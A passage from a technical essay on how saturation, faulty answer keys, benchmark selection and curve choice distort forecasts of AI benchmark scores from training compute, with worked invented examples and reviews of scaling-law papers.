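The loss of precision also affects the fitted curve. A sound fit to log-odds weights each model by n · p(1 − p), so noisy points count for less. The two strongest models, which matter most to forecasters, then get about 4% of the total weight. An unweighted fit gives them 40%, but then a single lucky or unlucky answer can tilt the line.

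### A ceiling set too high or too low

If 5% of the questions have wrong answer keys and every model loses those points, each score falls to 95% of its earlier value. The five models then score 11.3%, 47.5%, 83.7%, 93.3% and 94.8%.

An analyst who still assumes a ceiling of 100% will calculate log-odds that rise by 1.96, 1.73, 1.00 and finally 0.26, instead of by two each time. The last tenfold increase in compute seems to raise log-odds by only about an eighth as much as the first. This false slowdown is harder to spot than the one in raw accuracy because the conversion to log-odds is supposed to have removed the effect of the ceiling. The apparent log-odds can never exceed 2.94, the value for a score of 95%, however good the models become. If the analyst uses the original curve to estimate the strongest model's compute, the result is 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/36 of the true amount.

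The same fault affects the measure that Fogelson and colleagues call the "march of nines", which counts the nines in a model's reliability (90%, 99%, 99.9% and so on). In theory, the number of nines rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. But if 5% of the questions are faulty, no model can honestly score even 99%.

The remedy is to divide each score by the true ceiling before calculating the log-odds. That works only if the analyst knows the ceiling very accurately, as the next table shows for the three strongest models.

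| Assumed ceiling | Log-odds at 10²⁴ FLOP | At 10²⁵ | At 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.63 | 2.63 | 2.90 |
| 96% | 1.92 | 3.54 | 4.34 |
| 95% (correct) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 94% | 2.09 | 4.88 | none |

If the assumed ceiling is one point too high, the last step shrinks from 2 to 0.8. If it is one point too low, the second-to-last step grows from 2 to 2.8, which looks like an acceleration, and the strongest model scores above the supposed maximum. An audit of 100 random questions would typically leave an uncertainty of about four points either way, so it could easily lead to any of these results.

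Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge, contain errors. It also reports that leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and suggests that differences within this range could be random noise. Sampling error alone can't explain a five-point gap, because MMLU has about 14,000 test questions and its standard error near 90% is only a quarter of a point, but differences in how developers run the test could. If the gap is real, it is 0.6 in log-odds with a ceiling of 100%, and 2.5 if the flawed questions lower the ceiling to 93.5%.

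The same correction can be applied to the slow rise on SWE-bench Verified, from 74.9% to 80.9%. The gain in log-odds is 0.35 if the ceiling is 100%, but 1.25 if the ceiling is about 84%, as OpenAI's audit implies. Neither figure is reliable, because solutions had leaked. Still, the raw scores were poor evidence that coding ability was levelling off.

### Which benchmarks stay on the chart

Analysts usually drop a benchmark once it saturates and add a harder one, often only after models have started to score on it. Both practices select data based on the results, and they can bias a trend in opposite directions.

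Dropping saturated benchmarks exaggerates any slowdown in progress, because the benchmarks on which models improve fastest are dropped first. Suppose a model with 10²³ FLOP scores 50% on each of two benchmarks. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to the log-odds on the first and 0.5 on the second, perhaps because the second tests a skill that depends less on scale. The average gain per tenfold increase is 1.25. At 10²⁵ FLOP, models score 98% on the first benchmark and 73% on the second. If an analyst then drops the first as saturated, the average gain falls to 0.5, even though models are improving on each benchmark at the same rate as before.

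Adding hard benchmarks late has the reverse effect. Suppose a model trained with 10²² FLOP scores 1.8% on two difficult benchmarks, which again have slopes of 2 and 0.5. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the scores are 50% and 4.7%. If the analyst adds a benchmark only once the best model reaches 10%, the chart includes only the one with the steeper slope, and the average slope appears to be 2 instead of 1.25. Converting scores to log-odds corrects neither bias, because both come from the choice of benchmarks and not from their scale.

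An analyst who does both may find that the biases partly cancel, but this is not guaranteed. How far they cancel depends on how many fast benchmarks have already been removed and how many slow ones are not yet included, and a chart of the remaining benchmarks shows neither number.

Luck adds another bias when designers build a benchmark from questions that current models fail. As an extreme case, suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each question in a large pool correctly. The designers test it once and keep only the questions it got wrong. Its score on the new benchmark is therefore zero, but if they run the same model again, it will score about 50%. The next model will get the same boost, so a chart will show a leap in ability even if it is no better than the first. Real questions differ in difficulty, so the rebound is usually smaller.

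Luck can also steepen the upper end of a curve. If an analyst stops recording a benchmark the first time any model passes 95%, the last score on the chart is more likely than the others to be inflated by luck.

The safest procedure is to choose the benchmarks and the stopping rule before seeing the scores, and to keep testing new models on some old benchmarks and old models on some new ones. This costs money, and most of the extra results will be near the floor or the ceiling, where a single score gives little information, but they help check whether the choice of benchmarks created the trend.

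### Turning scores back into compute

Some researchers use the fitted curve in reverse, estimating compute from a score instead of predicting the score from compute. Any distortion of the slope then has a much larger effect on the estimate.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, use this approach to compare techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as web browsing or better prompts. These techniques raise scores on different benchmarks, so the gains are hard to compare directly. Davidson and colleagues convert them into a compute-equivalent gain, which they calculate in four steps:

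1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure its score with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A compute-equivalent gain of 5 means a technique improves the score as much as five times the training compute would. Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5, and several were above 20.

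The third step requires a curve, and a common choice is a straight line in the logarithm of compute. If the line climbs b points per tenfold increase and the technique adds Δ points, then

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(Δ/b)

The slope b sits in the denominator of an exponent, so a modest error in it can change the answer enormously.

Suppose a new technique raises scores on the invented benchmark exactly as much as ten times the compute would. It raises the model with 10²⁴ FLOP from 88% to 98.2%, an increase of 10.1 points. An analyst who uses the steep line through the first three models would estimate a compute-equivalent gain of 1.8, while the flat line through the last three gives 54. If the analyst applies the flat line to a model in the middle of the range, which the technique raises from 50% to 88%, the estimate is more than three million.

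Published estimates can reach this size. Minerva was a version of Google's language model PaLM with extra training on scientific papers. Davidson and colleagues fitted straight lines to the scores of ordinary PaLM models of different sizes, then used those lines to estimate the benefit of the extra training, both alone and combined with majority voting. In majority voting, a model answers each question many times and submits its most common answer.

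| Benchmark | Gain from extra training | Gain from extra training and majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8k | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM | 5 | 12 |

Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates "implausibly high" and conclude that the straight line probably doesn't describe how the scores grow. The results on MATH and OCWCourses, the two hardest of the four benchmarks, fit that explanation. On both, the smallest Minerva model beat the largest PaLM model, which had 67 times as many parameters, so ordinary PaLM was probably still on the flat stretch near the floor. A flat stretch at either end of the sigmoid inflates the estimate in the same way.

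Davidson and colleagues based another of their estimates on scores from just two ordinary models. They wanted to value an improved way of running a model as an agent on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 and had used an estimated ten times the compute. The new method added 39 points to an older agent's score, so the gain was equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400. A 20-point gap between the two models would have given about 90, and a 10-point gap nearly 8,000. Davidson and colleagues describe the estimate as very uncertain.

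The slope can even have the wrong sign. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, a model with 175 billion parameters scored lower than one with 52 billion. The formula then gave a compute-equivalent gain of 0.05 for asking the model to reason step by step, equivalent to losing 95% of its training compute. Davidson and colleagues reject that figure as meaningless and note that step-by-step reasoning raised the larger model's score by more than ten points.

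A high compute-equivalent gain may mean that a technique is very good, or only that extra compute does little to raise the benchmark score. Selective publication makes the second explanation more likely. Davidson and colleagues point out that researchers are more inclined to publish a comparison with larger models when it makes their method look good, so the highest gains may be due to weak baselines.

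A safer estimate uses no fitted curve. If a small model with the technique beats a larger model without it, the ratio of their compute is a lower limit on the gain. For Minerva's extra training on MATH, this limit is 67, far below the fitted 1,700 but much easier to defend. The method is unreliable near the ceiling, where a small model can match a larger one by chance. On the invented benchmark, a model with 10²⁵ FLOP has about an 8% chance of scoring at least as high as one with 10²⁶. Researchers who check a dozen of these smaller models will probably find one that matches the larger model.

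Estimates of algorithmic progress, the improvement in training methods over time, use the same inversion. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) contains a compact version:

growth in algorithmic efficiency = (growth in performance ÷ slope of performance against compute) − growth in compute

All the growth rates are logarithmic. The division converts the rise in performance into an equivalent rise in compute, and the paper attributes whatever actual compute growth doesn't explain to better methods. When METR's time horizon is used to measure performance, the result is an improvement of about 3.5 times a year. The slope comes from only two families of open models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, and the paper warns that it may not hold for others.

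Time horizon has no fixed maximum, so it avoids the worst of the problem. With accuracy, the result can vary widely depending on which models the line is fitted to. Suppose the best score on the invented benchmark rises from 88% to 98.2% in a year while compute triples. The true total gain is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, so better methods contributed a factor of 3.3. The flat line through the last three models puts that factor at 18. The steep line through the first three puts it at 0.6, which would mean that training methods had become worse.

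*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a more direct check, a search for models that reach an earlier model's estimated capability with less compute. The estimates combine many benchmarks, so a lucky score on one saturated test matters less. However, few models qualify for such comparisons.

### A dispute over flattening scores

In early 2026 two writers interpreted the same charts in opposite ways. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, plotted scores on four benchmarks against release date in *The Shape of the Thing* and described the improvement as exponential. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which the best models had reached 94%; Humanity's Last Exam; a collection of puzzles called Pencil Puzzle Bench; and GDPval, in which industry experts compare AI work with that of experienced professionals. He saw few signs of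 a slowdown on any of them, "at least until they reach the top possible score".

A reply on Substack, *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, objects that an exponential curve makes no sense for a score that cannot exceed 100%. Mollick's curve for GDPval doubled every 237 days and would have passed 100% within about six weeks. On GPQA Diamond, the latest eight models all fell below the fitted curve, a sign that the curve has the wrong shape. The critic argues that an S-shaped curve fits better and that the chart is therefore evidence of "logistic, slowing improvement".

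The critic is right about the exponential curves, but the conclusion that improvement is slowing doesn't follow. The invented benchmark also has a logistic curve, even though ability on it grows at a constant pace. Scores would flatten near 94% with either a real slowdown or steady progress. The critic raises the possibility of a ceiling effect and so turns to the other benchmarks. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) described GPQA as "clearly saturated", which supports Mollick's reading of that chart but doesn't show that progress stayed constant.

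The critic notes that the step from GPT-5.2 Thinking to GPT-5.4 on GDPval added only 12 points, less than any earlier step. GPT-5.4 had reached 83%, where points are harder to gain. The step is about 0.7 in log-odds, which would have added 17 points around the middle of the scale. Some of the apparent slowdown is therefore due to the ceiling. The chart had only five models, too few to tell whether the rest of the slowdown was real.

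Humanity's Last Exam gives the critic better evidence. A straight line fitted the scores about as well as an exponential, even though no model on the chart had reached 40%, far below a ceiling of 100%. At such low scores, steady growth in log-odds should make the curve bend upwards. If scores instead climb in a straight line from 10% to 40%, each ten-point gain adds less in log-odds than the last (0.8, then 0.5, then 0.4). But the chart had only nine models, and the exam excluded questions that the best models of the time could answer. Excluding them lowered the earliest scores and probably made the first gains look too large. Faulty questions may also have lowered the real ceiling.

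The charts also mix ability with spending. The critic reports that on Pencil Puzzle Bench, the top result from GPT-5.4 cost $8.08 per attempt, whereas GPT-5.1 at a lower setting cost $0.28. Part of the rise in score between them may reflect how long the models were allowed to work. The exponential fit on that chart also seems to leave out GPT-3.5 Turbo, perhaps because its score was zero and zero has no logarithm.

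METR's time horizons have no maximum, which should make it easier to tell a slowdown from a ceiling. METR found that they were growing exponentially. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to the 15 leading models in the same data, up to November 2025, and placed its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, on 6 June 2025. They presented this as a plausible alternative, not a forecast, and wrote that data alone generally can't rule out either interpretation.

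They also proposed that overall ability may be the product of several technologies, each with its own sigmoid, in which case it can keep growing roughly exponentially as long as a new technology takes off whenever an old one levels off. In their account, larger models drove the early growth and training in step-by-step reasoning drove the later growth, so sustaining it would require another breakthrough. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, since no process can grow forever. But knowing that a curve must flatten isn't enough to predict when it will. The airspeed record, one of the essay's examples, passed through three or four generations before it levelled off.

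Time horizons kept growing past the level at which the fitted sigmoid implied they would flatten. Until late 2025, according to One Useful Thing's *The Twilight of the Chatbots*, AI systems could handle tasks of about two hours but often made mistakes. A logistic curve reaches half its maximum at its inflection point, so a fit with its inflection point at that level implied a maximum of roughly four hours. A few months later, users could get sixteen hours or more of work from a single prompt.

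## Fitting curves that level off

To avoid forecasts above 100%, analysts usually fit a sigmoid with its own floor and ceiling:

accuracy = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−s(x − m)))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the midpoint, where accuracy is halfway between floor and ceiling, and s is the steepness. With a floor of 0, a ceiling of 1, m = 23 and s = 2, the curve describes the invented benchmark from the previous section. Owen's 2024 study fitted sigmoids directly to compute. Researchers since then have disagreed mainly about whether to predict accuracy from compute in one step or to predict loss first. They also differ in where they get the ceiling, and this choice matters more for a benchmark close to saturation.

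### One step or two

Loss falls smoothly with compute, so many researchers predict loss first and then convert it into accuracy. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They related the average share of wrong answers to the loss L on ordinary text:

error = ε − k · e^(−γL)

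The constants ε, k and γ are all fitted to the data, and ε is the error of a very weak model. Loss cannot fall below its irreducible part, so the formula implies a minimum error and therefore a maximum accuracy. Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error of their largest model on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using experiments that took a twentieth of that model's compute. They warn that the error on any single task can be hard to predict.

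Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried to predict single tasks. They trained 16 small models and used them to forecast the scores of two much larger ones, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The small models together took less than 1% of the larger models' compute. The first step predicts the task loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the text of the correct answer, from the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

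task loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The second step converts the task loss L into accuracy with a sigmoid:

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

On four of the eight tasks, the forecasts were within about two points. For the 7-billion-parameter model on MMLU, for example, the forecast was 48.4% and the model scored 49.0%. On the other four tasks, the average miss was 6.9 points. The worst miss was on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where the same model scored 61.9% against a forecast of 51.5%. The first step predicted too high a loss, and the second predicted too low an accuracy for any given loss, so both errors lowered the forecast.

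Some of the small models were too weak to show how accuracy would behave higher up the curve, so Bhagia and colleagues added an artificial data point to the second step, with a loss of zero and an accuracy of 100%. This assumed point kept the fit from failing on noisy tasks, but it also pulled the ceiling towards 100%.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss altogether. In December 2025 they proposed a direct law with only two constants per benchmark:

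−ln Q = A / C^α, or equivalently Q = e^(−A · C^(−α))

Q is accuracy, which Krajewski and colleagues first rescale for multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. They chose the formula because it matched their data, but it has the same form as the one Fogelson and colleagues derived from token probabilities. The formula gives a lopsided S-shaped curve that rises fastest at an accuracy of 37%, whereas a logistic curve rises fastest halfway up.

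The law, fitted to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, predicted scores for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Its average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points, and its largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Krajewski and colleagues report that the direct law is also more accurate than the two-step method. Its average relative error (the error as a share of the true score) was 2.0%, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. They describe these as averages over all benchmarks, but the 2.0% matches the average for just five multiple-choice benchmarks in their detailed results. Over all twelve benchmarks, the direct law's relative error was 4.7%. The comparison therefore seems to cover fewer benchmarks than they suggest.

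Bhagia and colleagues had tested a one-step formula a year earlier and preferred two steps. Their one-step version did worse on four tasks, including MMLU, and better on the other four. The set-ups differ enough to explain the disagreement. Bhagia and colleagues estimated seven constants from only 16 models, while Krajewski and colleagues estimated two from runs at dozens of compute budgets. Bhagia and colleagues were also forecasting much further ahead, to models with about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest of those 16. Neither paper shows which method is better for long forecasts when both use the same data.

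Krajewski and colleagues assume in their main law that a model with unlimited compute would answer every question correctly. They acknowledge that mislabelled questions make this false for some benchmarks, and in an appendix they offer a version with a lower ceiling.

### Why low scores cannot reveal the ceiling

An analyst can let the fitting program estimate the ceiling instead of assuming one, but this fails if all the models are still on the lower part of the curve. The table compares the invented benchmark with a second one that has the same steepness, a ceiling of 70% and a midpoint of 22.82.

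| Training compute (FLOP) | Accuracy with ceiling of 100% | Accuracy with ceiling of 70% | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.0 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.0 |
| 10²² | 11.9% | 11.4% | 0.5 |
| 10²³ | 50.0% | 41.2% | 8.8 |
| 10²⁴ | 88.1% | 64.0% | 24.1 |
| 10²⁵ | 98.2% | 69.1% | 29.1 |

The curves nearly coincide at the bottom because a sigmoid with a floor of zero is almost exactly exponential there:

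accuracy ≈ ceiling · e^(s(x − m))

Lowering the ceiling to 70% multiplies low scores by 0.7. Moving the midpoint left by 0.18 multiplies them by e^(0.36), or about 1.43, which cancels the first change. Every ceiling has a midpoint that offsets it in this way, so low scores can only determine the combination of the two.

More careful measurement helps very little. With 200 questions, the standard error at 10²² FLOP is 2.3 points, about four times the gap between the curves. An analyst would need roughly 13,000 questions to tell the curves apart at that point, even if everything else about them were known exactly. In a real fit, the steepness is also uncertain, which makes them even harder to tell apart.

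The gap appears only once the scores start to level off, and by then the forecast is much less useful. A ceiling estimated from earlier scores mostly reflects noise. It is safer to take the ceiling from an audit of the questions, or to repeat the forecast with several plausible ceilings. On this benchmark, an analyst whose largest model used 10²² FLOP could not justify a forecast for 10²⁵ FLOP narrower than 69% to 98%.

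### The best scores at each level of compute

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how high a score developers can reach after post-training with a given amount of pretraining compute, whereas most fitted curves describe a typical model. The study used about 7,000 models and six benchmarks. About 5,000 of the models had results on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, and Zhang and colleagues tested the rest themselves.

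For each benchmark they fitted a sigmoid that should have 98% of the models on or below it:

q(x) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βx)))

The floor is y₀ and the ceiling is y₀ + L, which cannot exceed 1. β must be zero or positive, so the curve never falls as compute grows. The fitting method, quantile regression, penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which leaves about 2% of the models above. The curve does not simply trace the highest scores, because every model family has outliers. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves give 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark and 42% on GPQA.

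To test whether the curves last, Zhang and colleagues sorted the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025. They fitted a curve to each of the first three periods and checked it against the models from the next period. If nothing had changed, 98% of the newer models would again have been on or below the curve.

| Type of curve | Average error in the share of later models below it |
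|---|---|
| Flat line that ignores compute | 3.6% |
| Separate level for each range of compute | 2.8% |
| Flexible rising curve | 2.4% |
| Sigmoid | 2.2% |

These percentages are errors in the share of models below the curve, so 2.2% does not mean that forecasts of accuracy were within 2.2 points. An average error of 2.2 points is not small, because only 2% of models should be above the curve. The share below can be at most two points too high, so in some groups clearly too many newer models must have scored above the curve. On a second measure, which also counts how far each model was from the curve, the sigmoid's error was 21% lower than the flat line's.

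Zhang and colleagues ran these checks only at levels of compute that appeared in both periods. The results are good evidence that a curve fitted to one generation of models can hold for the next, but they don't show whether it can predict the performance of larger models. Those predictions depend on the ceiling, which the data may determine poorly, as in the previous example.

On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve stayed within two points of the target. The share shifted somewhat on IFEval and most on MATH. Zhang and colleagues then tested about 2,400 more open models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old curves generally still marked the upper limit, but on MATH the newer models scored above it, mainly at high compute.

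In a second analysis, Zhang and colleagues estimated how far the limit moved between the beginning and end of their data, using the score that the top 2% of models with 13 billion parameters would reach. It rose from 3% to 94% on MATH, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge. Models fresh from pretraining were already close to the limit for their compute on MMLU-Pro, so post-training had added little, but they were far below it on MATH. A mathematics curve based on pretraining compute therefore goes out of date whenever post-training improves, and a ceiling fitted to the early models would have been useless two years later.

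### Training on the test task

Some of this movement may come from training on the test task, a problem that Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt described in a 2024 paper, *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Developers do this when they include training exercises that resemble a benchmark, such as multiple-choice questions in the same format, even if none of the actual test questions leak. Developers know which benchmarks are popular, so newer models tend to have had more of this training than older ones.

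Practice can make a scaling curve too steep as well as shift it. Suppose two older models were trained with 10²² and 10²³ FLOP and a newer one with 10²⁴, and that practice raised the newer model's log-odds as much as a tenfold increase in compute would. On the invented benchmark, the three models' log-odds are −2, 0 and 4. A straight line fitted to them rises by 3 for each tenfold increase in compute, although compute alone contributes only 2. Because the slope includes the effect of practice, the line will overestimate the score of a larger model that has had no more practice than the last one.

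Zhang and colleagues looked for a related effect on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. If scores on two tests both follow sigmoids in compute, the log-odds on one should be roughly linear in the log-odds on the other. The researchers therefore used scores on the older MATH-500 benchmark to predict AIME scores for 90 models, and checked whether models released after the competition did better than predicted. These models scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This method can detect leaked AIME questions, but training on competition mathematics in general would probably raise both scores and go undetected.

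### Curves for reinforcement learning

Developers now spend large amounts of compute on reinforcement learning, which the curves above leave out. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, propose a sigmoid for this stage alone:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is its starting value and A is its ceiling. C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the amount needed for half of the total gain, and B is the steepness of the curve.

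In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 hours of processor time. They fitted a sigmoid to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, which gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and the model levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same results gave a ceiling of 100%, which fell to 74% when they left out everything before 5,000 hours. The sigmoid's estimate stayed the same when they left out those results. In three repeats of a shorter run, the fitted ceiling varied by no more than 1.5 points.

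Fitting a sigmoid gave the right ceiling because the curve had already started to level off. Well past the midpoint, a sigmoid and a power law are almost the same. When Khatri and colleagues fitted the power law only to results between 30,000 and 60,000 hours, it also gave the right ceiling. The forecast covered only a doubling of compute. It shows that a sigmoid can extend a curve that is already levelling off, which is much easier than predicting a plateau from low scores.

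The ceiling in this formula depends on the training method as well as the questions. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, the fitted ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. A larger model and longer reasoning also raised it. A plateau in reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is close to its own ceiling.

Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to results on 1,000 problems held back from the training data. Progress on such problems does not always carry over to other tests. Some runs that processed fewer problems per training step kept improving on the held-back problems after they had stalled on outside benchmarks.

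In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared the sigmoid with a simpler formula, a straight line in the logarithm of compute. They trained two copies of the same model, one on mathematics problems and the other on the same problems plus some coding problems. Up to step 200, each formula explained more than 99% of the variation on average, and the two curves were often almost indistinguishable.

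Cheng and colleagues then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run began to level off, and the sigmoid better predicted its average score and its results on MATH-500, AIME and a planning benchmark. Nothing in the earlier fits had shown which formula would predict the later results better. Forecasts for mathematics were more reliable than those for coding and planning.

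Cheng and colleagues also explain why the formulas agree at first. They prove that, in a simplified model of learning, both approximate the same process over a short range, with an error that grows at most with the square of the range. As with the first three scores on the invented benchmark, a close fit to the data is no reason to trust one formula's long-range forecast over the other's.

### Hints for models that score near zero

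Fitting a curve is also difficult when small models get almost nothing right. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, published in November 2026, get usable scores from such models by giving them help. They used three kinds of hint:

- Truncation shows the model the first part of a worked solution.
- Masking shows it the whole solution with some of the words hidden.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token that the weaker model writes.

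The amount of help, H, can vary continuously, and H = 0 is the original benchmark. Accuracy rose smoothly with H, much as it does with compute, so van Adrichem and colleagues fitted both at once:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) / (1 + e^(−(β₁x + β₂H + β₃))))

F is a minimum score that keeps the curve flat for very weak models, and L and A are the sigmoid's lower and upper limits. The ratio β₂/β₁ is the increase in x that has the same effect as one unit of help. After fitting the formula to small models at many hint levels, the analyst sets H to zero to forecast a large model's score on the original benchmark.

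Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K with Delphi, a series of models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. Without hints, scores stayed near zero up to about 10²² FLOP. When the models could see half the words of a solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP scored above 7%. Using logit mixing and only the models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, they predicted the largest model's score of 25.9% to within three points. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOP barely improved it.

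Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. Ordinary fits were sometimes far off, and one based on the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%. The main comparisons leave out cases where every model already scored above zero, so hints would probably help less on an average benchmark. The logit-mixing forecasts also relied on several training runs at most model sizes, and their average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points with a single run at each size.

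The ceiling remains a problem with hints. In logit mixing, every model's accuracy approaches the teacher's as H grows, so the fitted A describes the teacher rather than the original benchmark. The ceiling hardly mattered for targets of 12% or 26%, but it would matter for a forecast of 90%. The opposite approach, making a saturated benchmark gradually harder, might help there. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jones that varied the size of a game's board and found that the curve shifted but kept its shape. They did not try this with language models. Their own method needs a worked solution for every problem, and they expect unsaturated benchmarks of this kind to become harder to write.

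### How often the curves work

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reached a much less favourable conclusion from some of the same data. A downstream task is one on which researchers test a model after training, as opposed to predicting text. Lourie and colleagues took the 46 tasks from which Gadre and colleagues had chosen their 17 and sorted them by how scores changed as loss fell. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the others, they got worse, rose and then fell, varied too much to show a pattern, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

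Much of the disagreement arises because the groups were trying to predict different things. Gadre and colleagues predicted an average over 17 tasks, in which the irregularities of single tasks partly cancel. On each of these tasks, at least one small model had also scored ten points above random guessing. Some of the tasks still gave irregular results individually. For example, Lourie and colleagues found that scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, did not rise steadily in these data.

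The definition of success matters too. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if a simple transformation turned its scores into a straight line. They counted a sudden rise along a sigmoid as a failure because they considered such a curve hard to extrapolate. That is reasonable for someone who has only the low scores, as the example with two ceilings shows, but someone who has scores beyond the bend could still fit some of these tasks well.

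The more successful studies also left out difficult cases. Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored less than five points above guessing. Bhagia and colleagues excluded two tasks, BoolQ and Winogrande, because scores did not rise steadily across their small models. These exclusions are sensible, but the resulting error rates apply only to runs and tasks that pass the same checks.

Small differences in set-up can also change the result. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found that three showed different trends. Results on CommonsenseQA were erratic in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in one study because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which training data appeared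 better.

The 39% comes from one collection of tasks and mostly small models, many of which probably scored close to the floor, so it is not a general success rate. It is still a useful warning for anyone forecasting a single skill, because the best results come from averages or from tasks selected to be predictable.

Bhagia and colleagues suggest identifying difficult tasks in advance by measuring how much the loss fluctuates near the end of training in the largest of the small models. Across ten tasks, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in predicting accuracy from loss. But Winogrande had by far the largest fluctuation and also the largest error. Without it, the correlation drops to about 0.33, which is too weak to predict with any confidence which forecasts will fail.

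## Measures finer than the share of right answers

Forecasts of accuracy on individual tasks often fail even when loss falls exactly as predicted, partly because of how benchmarks score a model's predictions. A model that gives the right option only slightly more probability than the others earns the same point as one that gives it nearly all the probability. Other measures record that difference, so they can still show improvement after accuracy has reached its maximum, though they have weaknesses of their own.

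### From log-probability to right or wrong

On many multiple-choice benchmarks the model doesn't write an answer at all. Researchers look up the probability it gives to each option and calculate a score from those numbers. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed this calculation step by step:

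1. Take the log-probability of the correct option, which is the natural logarithm of the chance that the model would write it next, out of everything it could write. This is the loss on a single answer with the sign reversed.
2. Convert it into an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the combined probability of all the listed options. The result is the correct option's share.
4. Award a point if the correct option has the largest share.

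The Brier score replaces the last step with a sum over the options:

Brier score = Σ (outcome − share)²

The outcome is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A perfect answer scores 0, and complete confidence in a wrong option scores 2.

An invented example shows what each step does. Four models answer a question with four options, of which A is correct and B is a tempting mistake. Each model has ten times the compute of the one before.

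| Training compute (FLOP) | Log-probability of A | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C or D | A's share | Brier score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | −3.91 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 25% | 0.78 | wrong |
| 10²² | −3.00 | 5.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 50% | 0.34 | right |
| 10²³ | −2.08 | 12.5% | 15.0% | 3.75% | 40% | 0.60 | wrong |
| 10²⁴ | −1.16 | 31.3% | 15.0% | 3.75% | 62.5% | 0.23 | right |

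The log-probability of A rises by 0.92 with each tenfold increase in compute, which gives a straight line. Ordinary probability bends the line but keeps the models in order. A's share falls between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, because A becomes 2.5 times as likely but B becomes 7.5 times as likely. Accuracy records only wrong, right, wrong, right as compute increases. The rank correlation with compute is 1 for log-probability and probability, 0.8 for the share and the Brier score (with its sign reversed), and 0.45 for accuracy.

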